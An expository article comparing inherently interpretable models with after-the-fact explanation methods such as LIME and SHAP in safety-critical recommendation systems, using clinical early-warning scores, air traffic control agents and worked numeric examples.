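# Interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations in safety-critical recommendation systems

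## Two ways to show why a system recommends an action

A safety-critical recommendation system is software that recommends an action to a person, who then decides what to do, in situations where the wrong action can injure or kill. Hospitals use such systems to find ward patients who may need intensive care, and researchers are trying them out as advisers to air traffic controllers. People who have to accept or reject this advice have reason to ask what produced it. To show them, builders can either use a model whose workings a person can read, or keep a model that nobody can read and add a separate layer that explains its advice.

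One medical example is eCARTv5, an early warning score for hospital ward patients. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on nearly two million hospital admissions in the United States. The system uses 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing records, to estimate the chance that a patient will die or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. It recalculates whenever staff enter a new observation and rescales the result to a score between 0 and 100. The study examined alerts at scores of 93 (moderate risk) and 97 (high risk). The hospital decides what staff should do when an alert arrives.

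Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, is developing software agents that propose changes of heading or flight level to air traffic controllers, who must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud as they watched two of these agents run a simulated sector. The agents were Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which plans for many aircraft jointly.

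Cockpit collision-avoidance systems are a borderline case of recommendation systems, because the pilot's only decision is whether to reject the advice. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the system's advice immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

### A readable calculation or an added explanation

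In an interpretable model, a person can read the parts that compute the output. One example is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, it is the standard score for adults across NHS England, and staff calculate it from a patient's vital signs using a scheme devised by clinical experts. A nurse who is alarmed by the total can check which measurements added points.

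No single property makes a model interpretable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin treats interpretability as specific to each field in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an essay that started much of the current argument. An interpretable model might use very few variables, add up separate contributions, or obey a rule such as "risk never falls as age rises". A system written as rules can still be hard to understand. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s, consists of rules, but an engineer working for the US aviation regulator told a 2014 safety forum that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014).

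A model is opaque if its computation is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. eCARTv5 is opaque because it combines many decision trees. Churpek and colleagues call models of this type difficult to interpret, and they want explanation methods that show clinicians which variables are driving an individual patient's risk.

Such a method is an explanation layer, a separate procedure or model that explains an opaque model's output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes a small example, in which a neural network steers one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, the network scores three actions (turn left by 5 degrees, hold the heading, turn right by 5 degrees) and picks the highest-scoring one. The explanation layer is a bar chart of how sensitive the highest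 score is to each input, such as the aircraft's position or its distance from the target. Removing the chart would not change the aircraft's path, whereas removing the points from NEWS2 would leave it without a score.

Researchers use the terms "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from the literature and finds that some authors treat the two as synonyms while others distinguish them sharply. Procter and colleagues make a different distinction. They use "explainability" for whether an agent picks out the right aircraft as relevant, and "interpretability" for whether its plans then make sense.

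### A score is not yet advice

An invented model makes the next distinction easier to see. It estimates a ward patient's risk of deteriorating from two signs: high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and low blood pressure. Every patient starts at 10%. High lactate adds 20 percentage points, low blood pressure adds 10, and the two together add a further 30. With *L* and *B* equal to 1 when the sign is present and 0 when it is absent:

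risk = 10 + 20*L* + 10*B* + 30*LB*

The hospital advises transfer to intensive care when the risk is 40% or higher. Our patient has both signs, so the risk is 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70%, and the hospital advises transfer. The last column of the table uses the same model with a lower threshold.

| Signs present | Risk | Advice, threshold 40% | Advice, threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | Stay on ward | Stay on ward |
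| Low blood pressure only | 20% | Stay on ward | Stay on ward |
| High lactate only | 30% | Stay on ward | Transfer |
| Both (our patient) | 70% | Transfer | Transfer |

At a threshold of 40%, our patient's blood pressure determines the advice, because with normal blood pressure the risk would have been 30% and the patient would have stayed. At a threshold of 25%, the system would have recommended a transfer even if the patient's blood pressure had been normal. The model and any explanation of the 70% risk are the same at both thresholds. Explaining why the risk is 70% is therefore not enough to show the doctor why the system prefers a transfer.

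Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) gave an extreme example of this in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. In their example, a system acts whenever the score *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃ reaches 1. All three inputs are present, so the score is 22. They then computed each input's Shapley value, a standard measure of importance that averages how much an input adds to the score over every order in which the inputs could arrive. *A*₃ has the highest value, 10, and the other two have 6 each. A person who read this ranking as the reason for the action would be misled, because *A*₃ has no influence on the decision. The score reaches 1 without *A*₃ if *A*₁ or *A*₂ is present, and *A*₃ adds nothing if both are absent.

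Mehmeti and colleagues' bar chart has a related limitation. It shows only which inputs affect the recommended turn's score, so an input that raised the scores of all three actions equally would get a tall bar even though it gave no reason to turn left rather than right.

Turning a score into advice usually takes a judgement about how bad each outcome would be, and a threshold tends to hide that judgement. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, makes it visible, at least to its engineers. In the design that the Flight Safety Foundation described, the system reduces the situation to five variables every second, looks up a penalty for each possible action, and picks the action with the lowest penalty. In one example, giving no alert had a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off had a penalty of 0.1, so the system advised the pilot to level off. These penalties depend on weights that the designers chose.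 For example, if a near collision counts as −1, an alert might count as −0.01. A full explanation of the advice to level off therefore includes the designers' decision about how much an unnecessary alert matters.

The choice of threshold also matters on a ward. In the retrospective data, raising eCARTv5's threshold from 93 to 97 reduced the share of deteriorations it caught from 51.8% to 38.6%, and raised the share of its alerts that were right from 9.0% to 14.2%. Staff also act on information that no score includes. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, a study of 264 transfers, 38% of the patients had a NEWS below 5, a common alert threshold, before they moved.

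### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can be good in several senses, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the output. Judging it requires changing the input or the model's internal variables and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on keeping the two separate and warned that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

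When the explanation is itself a simpler stand-in model, fidelity measures how closely its outputs match the opaque model's. For yes-or-no advice, one can count how often the two models agree. For probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses the average squared gap, E[(*g*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))²], where *f* is the opaque model, *g* the stand-in, and *X* an input drawn from a stated set of cases. A smaller gap means higher fidelity. The result depends on which cases are in the set, and it does not measure whether either model's outputs are correct.

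A stand-in model can reproduce most of another model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a stand-in that does use race could reproduce most of the predictions. The explanation would then be "because they are black", which is false of the original model. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a secret commercial model used in American courts, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures separately whether two models agree in their outputs and whether the same inputs matter to both.

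An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. If developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to an opaque model, its sentences will sound like good human reasons, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. Another example, also from Jacovi and Goldberg, is an imaginary display that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its output. Better decisions are valuable, but they don't show that an explanation is faithful.

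An explanation can accurately reflect how a system reached its recommendation without convincing experts. Hawk flagged an aircraft, TomJet, as relevant because its rules detected a risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with it. The controllers were unconvinced because the gap was closing at 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". This was still Hawk's real reason, assuming the display shows what its rules act on, as Procter and colleagues describe. The explanation was useful because it let the controllers see that Hawk was too cautious.

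An explanation can have faithfulness without fidelity. In the intensive-care example, the sentence "with normal lactate this patient's risk would be 20%" is correct, but it is not a stand-in model, so nobody could use it to reproduce the system's advice for another patient.

### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

The phrase "what actually drove the output" is still imprecise. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer Guide Labs, makes it more precise with two conditions. It defines faithfulness relative to a particular model, a stated family of interventions (possible changes to the input or to the model's internal variables) and a tolerance for error.

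Their first condition, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance. Suppose an explanation layer credits our patient's lactate with 20 points, the number beside lactate in the formula. Normal lactate should then lower the risk from 70% to 50%, and the advice should still be to transfer. The risk actually falls to 20%, because the 30 points for the combination also disappear. The explanation is therefore off by 30 points, and the system no longer advises a transfer.

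Crediting lactate with 50 points would fix that check, and crediting blood pressure with 40 would fix the matching one. But together these credits imply that removing both signs lowers the risk by 90 points, when it actually falls by 60. If each sign must have one fixed number and the numbers must add up, the best compromise is 40 for lactate and 30 for blood pressure, which misses each of the three checks by 10 points. An error of 10 points can still mislead the doctor about the recommendation. With 30 points for blood pressure, the explanation implies that normal pressure would leave the risk at 40%, just enough for transfer, whereas the model would give 30% and recommend staying.

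Validity, the other condition, requires that the developers trained the model on inputs changed in the way the test changes them, or otherwise prepared it for them. If they didn't, the test measures how the model behaves on inputs it wasn't prepared for. Setting lactate to zero would be a poor test of a hospital model, since no living patient has a lactate of zero. Leaving it blank may be better. In eCARTv5's data, a lactate result counts as missing after 24 hours, so training included many such blanks. But doctors tend to order the test for patients who are already getting worse, so a blank partly indicates that nobody was worried, and removing a result also removes evidence of a doctor's concern.

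Validity is a demanding condition, and it favors Guide Labs, which builds its explanations in during training. Someone who adds an explanation layer to a finished model can choose the changes carefully but cannot train the model for them. The condition still seems right for measurement. The definition does not exempt interpretable models either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other, and Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified questions about a model, not everything that happens inside it.

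### The dispute

Rudin held that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than rely on explanations of opaque ones. She added that the supposed loss of accuracy is often a myth when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables. One reply is that opaque models can be more accurate. In the retrospective test, eCARTv5 scored 0.834 against 0.766 for the original NEWS, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the model ranks every case of deterioration above every case without it. The comparison somewhat favors the opaque model, because eCARTv5 also had far more information. Another reply, quoted in the review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, is that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody fully understands, and that rigorous testing is a better guide than a theory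 of why something works. The rebuttal in the same review is that a drug's measured effect often carries over to new settings, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations, at least for decisions about a single patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that nobody has to choose between validation and explanation. They would test every tool thoroughly, prefer a simple model wherever one is adequate, and use explanations to catch implausible models before a trial begins.

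## How interpretable models are built and what they guarantee

Builders make a model interpretable by restricting its form before training, for example to a short list of rules or a sum of separate contributions. An algorithm then finds the model of that form that best fits the data. Because the parts that a person reads also compute the output, the explanation is guaranteed to match the model's calculation. The model can still be wrong about patients or aircraft, and the guarantee is of little use if the parts are too complicated to read.

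### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, an algorithm that learns such lists from data. From criminal records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

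1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Anyone can check a prediction against this list in seconds and spot the list's oddities. For example, the list predicts that a 22-year-old woman with three earlier offences will be re-arrested, but that a 19-year-old woman with the same record will not.

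CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

*R* = share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

The constant *λ* is the penalty for each rule in the list except the default at the end. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Older methods add whichever condition looks best at each step, and their users cannot tell how far the result is from the best possible list. CORELS proves that its list is the best by discarding whole groups of lists at once. Suppose *λ* is 0.005 and the best list so far has an *R* of 0.300. If the first two rules of another list misclassify 29.5% of all cases, later rules cannot correct those errors because they apply only to the remaining cases. Every list that starts with these two rules must therefore have an *R* of at least 0.295 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.305, so CORELS can discard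 them all. On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove it was the best.

The proof shows that no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower *R* on the training data. Another kind of model might still do better, and another list might do better on new cases.

*R* also counts every error equally, so it poorly suits decisions where some errors kill. Angelino and colleagues proved that each rule in an optimal list must decide at least a fraction *λ* of training cases. With *λ* at 0.005, or 5 in 1,000, a rule for a lethal complication that affects 3 patients in 1,000 could not enter the list, however accurate it was. They warn against using CORELS models to make policy, because the models are not causal and ignore both the consequences of different errors and the cost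 of gathering information.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives each input a small whole number of points, which staff can add up by hand. One example is NEWS2, and another is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke, and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. An 80-year-old with diabetes and a previous stroke scores four points, which means a risk of 8.5%. A panel of experts chose the inputs and the points.

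Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed RiskSLIM, an algorithm that learns the points from data. It converts a total score *s* (the points plus a constant) into a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and looks for the points that minimise

average loss + *C*₀ × number of inputs that receive points

The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For a patient who deteriorates, the loss is about 0.1 if the model predicted a 90% risk and 4.6 if it predicted a 1% risk. RiskSLIM is therefore designed to produce accurate probabilities, whereas CORELS is designed to make few yes-or-no errors. A hospital can choose its alert threshold after the score is built.

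Under this formula, each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If a patient with no points has a risk of 5%, one, two and three points mean roughly 12%, 27% and 50%. These large steps are one drawback of a score simple enough for a nurse to add up without a computer.

The common way to make such a score is to fit an ordinary statistical model and round its weights. A weight of 0.4 becomes 0, which removes that input from the score. Rounding can also pull the predicted risks away from the observed ones in ways that are hard to repair. RiskSLIM considers only whole-number weights from the start. Builders can add their own requirements, such as a limit on the number of inputs or a minimum risk for patients with a particular combination of signs. If RiskSLIM proves that a score is the best possible under these requirements and it is still poor, the builders know the requirements are too strict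 and a longer search would not help.

That search can take a long time. In a test with 50,000 simulated cases and 20 inputs, a standard algorithm stalled on its 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours. The algorithm that Ustun and Rudin designed for the problem came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and found the best score in just under four hours.

Interpretable models also take people's time to build. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by adding, removing and rounding variables before RiskSLIM helped. Experts also have to decide what counts as interpretable in their field, and many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because a flawed model costs more than analysts and computers do. That seems right for a score that thousands of wards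 will use, but less obvious for a hospital that needs a model for its own patients and has nobody to build it.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values it reads off the curves. Many such models also include terms for pairs of inputs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general formula:

*g*(prediction) = *β*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

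Here *β*₀ is a starting value, *fᵢ* is the curve for input *i*, and *fᵢⱼ* is a surface showing what inputs *i* and *j* add jointly. The function *g* sets the scale on which the terms add up. The intensive-care model from the previous section has this form, with a starting value of 10, one term for each sign and one for the pair. In that model, *g* changes nothing because the terms are already percentage points.

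| Signs present | Start | High lactate | Low blood pressure | Both together | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| High lactate only | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Both (our patient) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 70% |

The displayed terms (20, 10 and 30) reproduce every output exactly. They also give the right answer when a sign disappears, if the reader removes every term that depends on it. The pairwise term therefore eliminates the 10-point errors that remained when each sign was limited to one fixed number.

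The explainable boosting machine is a widely used way to learn such a model. It builds the curves out of many small decision trees. Suppose that the four kinds of patient in the table are equally common and that the algorithm has to learn their risks. The training loop runs like this:

1. Start every patient at the average risk, 32.5%. For our patient this is 37.5 points too low.
2. Fit a small tree to the errors, allowing it to use only lactate. On average, the predictions are 17.5 points too low for patients with high lactate and 17.5 too high for the others.
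3. Add a small fraction of this correction to the lactate curve. With a fraction of one tenth, high lactate gains 1.75 points and normal lactate loses 1.75.
4. Recompute the errors and do the same for blood pressure. Then return to lactate, and keep cycling through the inputs, often for thousands of rounds.
5. Freeze the curves, find the pairs of inputs that best account for the remaining errors, and fit a surface to each chosen pair in the same way.

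In our example, the fitted curves add 17.5 points for high lactate and 12.5 for low blood pressure, which puts our patient at 62.5%. The pairwise surface adds the remaining 7.5 points. Each tree in the first stage uses a single input, so all the trees for that input add up to one curve, and nobody has to read the individual trees. In an ordinary boosted model, one tree can mix many inputs, so their contributions can't be separated this way.

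The finished model gives the same four risks as the table, but lactate now gets 17.5 points instead of 20, and the pair gets 7.5 instead of 30. Both versions are exact. The numbers differ because the table compares each patient with someone who has neither sign, while the boosting machine compares each patient with the average. So even though the model is completely open, a doctor who sees "lactate: +17.5" needs to know which comparison it uses.

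### Curves that are too irregular to check

Koike argues that explainable boosting machines and similar models learn curves and surfaces with so many sharp local jumps that people cannot sensibly compare them with what they know about the field. The curves and surfaces still add up exactly to the model's score. But if the risk curve for lactate jumps at one value and drops again at the next, a doctor cannot tell whether the jump reflects physiology or a few unusual patients. Having many parts also makes a model harder to judge. A model with eCARTv5's 97 inputs would have 97 curves and could have up to 4,656 pairwise surfaces, although builders normally keep only a few.

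Koike's remedy, BAM, restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. In the main tests, which used 15 such terms, BAM was somewhat less accurate on most datasets than additive models that allow freer surfaces. In a smaller example, three terms predict whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, the starting value is −0.010 and the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. These add up to about −1.92, nearly all of which comes from the second term.

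Those numbers are on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for yes-or-no predictions, and the total of −1.92 means a 13% chance of survival. Without the −2.012 term, the passenger's chance would have been 52%. The same term would lower a 99% chance only to 93%. The displayed terms still add up exactly, but a reader cannot convert one into percentage points without knowing the sum of the others.

Another way to keep the curves simple is to build them from thresholds, as *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) does. When it predicts a category, it keeps at most one low and one high cutoff for each numerical input. On data from patients with a chronic liver disease, it learned a cutoff of 5.94 mg/dL for bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. Of the 62 patients above the cutoff, 58.1% had the most advanced stage of disease, compared with 35.0% of all patients.

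This rule is easy to read, but readers can still misinterpret it. A patient with a bilirubin of 4 gets no points for high bilirubin, even though the normal range ends at 1.2. Zhao and Welsch describe their cutoffs as predictive rules, not diagnostic thresholds. Unless the builders include a separate flag for missing results, the model also treats a missing value as no evidence, so a patient whose bilirubin nobody measured would get the same points for it as a patient whose result was normal. The standard version has no terms for pairs of inputs, so it could not represent the 30 extra points for high lactate and low blood pressure together.

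### Trees that output a treatment

All the models so far predict what will happen, and someone still has to turn the prediction into advice. A treatment-policy tree outputs the advice directly. Each path through the tree tests one or more facts about the patient and ends in an action. One such tree might be "if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, transfer to intensive care; otherwise, keep on the ward". This tree gives the same advice as our additive model with a threshold of 40%, but an algorithm would learn it differently, by searching for the tree whose advice leads to the best average outcome.

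The difficulty is that a medical record shows what happened under the treatment the patient received and never what would have happened under the alternative. A common solution is to use only the patients whose actual treatment matches the tree's advice, and to give more weight to those who received a treatment that was rare for patients like them:

estimated value of a tree = (1/*n*) × sum of *Yᵢ*/*eᵢ* over the matching patients

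*Yᵢ* is the patient's outcome (here, 1 for survival and 0 for death), *eᵢ* is the probability that a similar patient would receive that treatment, and *n* is the total number of patients, matching or not.

Suppose 100 past patients had both signs. Doctors transferred 80, of whom 60 survived, and kept 20 on the ward, of whom 12 survived. The estimate is 60/0.8 = 75 survivors for transferring everyone and 12/0.2 = 60 for keeping everyone on the ward. The algorithm therefore puts "transfer" at the end of this branch. It compares many possible trees in this way. Their number grows very quickly with depth, so an exhaustive search is practical only for shallow trees.

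The calculation depends on the recorded inputs including everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. If the doctors kept the frailest patients on the ward because they thought intensive care could not help them, some of the 15-point difference would come from frailty, and the tree would overstate the benefit of a transfer. Nobody could discover this by reading the tree, because frailty does not appear in it. A branch that ends in "transfer" also looks the same whether the estimated gain was 15 lives in 100 or one, so readers cannot tell how close the decision was.

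### A readable model can be wrong about the world

Models that only predict have the same problem. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) stresses that a transparent model shows which correlations it uses, but that these correlations may not be causal.

In our example, the formula gives a risk of 70% with low blood pressure and 30% with normal pressure. Both figures are faithful to the model, but it could be badly wrong to infer that raising the pressure with a drug would cut the patient's risk by 40 points. In the training data, most patients with normal pressure had it without a drug, and many were probably less ill in ways that the two inputs do not capture. A treatment might also change the lactate level, in which case it would be wrong to change only the pressure in the formula.

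Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a diagram of what causes what, fitting a separate readable model for each variable from its direct causes, and passing the effects of a change through the whole diagram. This makes the assumptions visible, so experts can argue about them. But Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that nobody can confirm that such a diagram is exactly right in a real application.

Readability still helps experts catch some errors. A doctor who sees that a model predicts lower risk for patients with a dangerous condition can object before anyone uses the model. An error in a direction experts find plausible is much harder to notice.

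### Concept bottlenecks

Rules and curves work when each input means something to a person, which a single pixel of an X-ray does not. For inputs like these, a concept bottleneck splits a neural network into two parts. The first turns the raw input into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "fluid in the lungs" or "enlarged heart". The second computes the output from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum. Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the final answer, and it penalises errors in both. A doctor can read the concept scores, correct any that are wrong, and see how the output changes.

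The concept scores still come from an opaque network. A doctor can see that "fluid in the lungs" raised the predicted risk, but not how the network detected the fluid.

The names can also be incomplete. Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and the network can learn to use small differences between them. Suppose the score for "fluid in the lungs" is slightly higher whenever the image came from a portable X-ray machine, which staff use for patients too ill to move. The second part of the network can use that difference to improve its predictions, which researchers call concept leakage. The displayed contribution would still be numerically correct, because changing the score would change the output by the displayed amount, but the name would describe only part of what the score contains. One defence is to train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from the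 true concept labels and the final answer cannot distort the scores.

Builders can also make interpretable image models without named concepts. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities to determine its answer. A person can see which parts the network treats as similar, but may have to guess whether the reason is colour, shape or texture.

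### Steerling-8B and the five conditions

Guide Labs applied the same idea to Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model with about eight billion parameters. The company's business is interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

The model learns by filling in hidden words. An ordinary neural network first turns the text into a list of numbers, *h*, for each position. In most language models, a final layer uses *h* directly to score every possible word. Steerling-8B inserts a concept layer that splits *h* into three parts:

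*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named part is a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each of more than 33,000 concepts. The unnamed part has the same structure but uses a much larger set of directions that the model learns on its own. Since the final layer only multiplies and adds, a word's score splits into the same three parts, and the named part splits further into one exact contribution per concept.

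The split is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so exactness doesn't show that the concepts explain the score. If a word's score is 5, a split of 3 from named concepts, 1 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder is exact, but so is a split of 0, 0 and 5, which explains nothing. To keep the model from relying on the remainder, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop parts of it during training. They also train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and penalise overlap between the two groups.

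Under one definition, a model is inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions. Two of these are agreement and validity, the previous section's conditions for a faithful explanation.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The concept layer lies on the path to every word |
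| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance | Concept contributions add up exactly |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the changes that the test makes | Training hides words at random, so a missing word is familiar |
| Interpretation | The human description matches what the variable encodes | Training texts carry concept labels |
| Coverage | The explained variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the rest is reported | Training discourages use of the remainder |

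Interpretation is the hardest condition to establish. Other language models wrote and assigned the labels, because people could not label more than a trillion words and word fragments. To test the concept library, nine people looked at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and noise in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the library's names slightly higher than names written by other people. These results are decent evidence that many of the names make sense, but they do not establish that a variable in the trained model encodes exactly what its name describes.

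Leakage is still possible here. At the start of training, the model receives only the true concept labels. It then relies more and more on its own estimates, and training it to predict the next missing word can again push extra information into them. Coverage also needs care, because a person may understand very little of a score that comes mostly from unnamed concepts, even if the remainder is tiny.

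The guarantee covers only specified questions about the model. Madsen and colleagues specify three: which parts of the input mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training texts resemble the output. Only the question about concepts gets an exact answer. To find similar training texts, the system searches an index that a different model produced, and the paper presents the results as similar texts, not as causes of the output. The system ranks the input words using integrated gradients, which gradually turns a blank into the real word and averages how sensitive the output is along the way. This method is also commonly used to explain opaque models, but Steerling-8B has the advantage that its training made the blank a familiar input.

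## How explanation layers work

Most explanation layers submit altered copies of a patient's record to the finished model and infer from the outputs which inputs mattered. Others also use the model's internal calculations. Two layers can give very different numbers for the same patient, even if both calculate correctly, because they measure different things.

The intensive-care model is a good example because anyone can check an explanation against its formula. If a hospital bought the model without the formula, an explanation layer could still find all four risks, from 10% with neither sign to 70% with both, by submitting each of the four kinds of patient to the model.

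### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds a simple stand-in model that only has to be accurate near one case. It works like this:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
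4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best matches the model's outputs, counting the closest copies most.

The user sees the numbers from the last step. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

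LIME's output is therefore the simple sum that best imitates the model around this case, and it depends on how far "around" extends. If all four versions of our patient count equally, the best sum gives 35 points to lactate and 25 to blood pressure. If a copy's weight halves with each sign removed, lactate gets 40 and blood pressure 30. If the weights fall more steeply still, the numbers approach 50 and 40, which are the effects of removing one sign at a time. A doctor who saw only one of these pairs could not know that another setting would have produced a different one.

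The sum also gives the wrong risk for the patient it is meant to explain. The first version gives 62.5% and the second 66.7%, instead of 70%, because the sum has no term for the two signs occurring together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for a simple sum to fit, even close to the case being explained, and they suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. They also note that the chosen parts may be unable to express the real reason. For example, no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro". Random sampling adds further uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

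A rough stand-in can expose a bad model even if the contributions it estimates are inexact. One classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-out test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier would fail on text from other sources.

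### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) calls it the dominant method for explaining individual predictions. SHAP calculates Shapley values by starting from a baseline, adding the patient's inputs one at a time, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction over every possible order.

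With a baseline of neither sign, our patient's risk has to climb from 10% to 70%. There are two orders:

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 (10% to 30%) | 40 (30% to 70%) | 60 |
| Blood pressure first | 50 (20% to 70%) | 10 (10% to 20%) | 60 |
| Average | **35** | **25** | **60** |

The general formula for input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

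Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which the inputs before *i* are exactly those in *S*. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

Shapley values divide the difference between the baseline and the model's output among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that a fair division should have, and only Shapley values have all three. The baseline and the shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

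The numbers do not measure how the risk would change if an input changed. Removing high lactate from our patient would lower the risk by 50 points, to 20%. A doctor who took the 35 as the effect of removal would expect a risk of 35%, even though the 35 is calculated correctly. The same mistake is worse for blood pressure because it reverses the advice. Subtracting its 25 points leaves 45%, above the 40% threshold, so the doctor would expect the system to recommend a transfer even with normal pressure. The model would actually give 30% and recommend staying on the ward.

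The gap comes from the 30 points that need both signs. The Shapley calculation gives half of them to each sign, so lactate gets 20 + 15 = 35 and blood pressure gets 10 + 15 = 25. But removing either sign removes all 30. A bar chart of the two values doesn't show this, so a reader could not distinguish our model from one in which lactate always adds 35 points and low blood pressure always adds 25.

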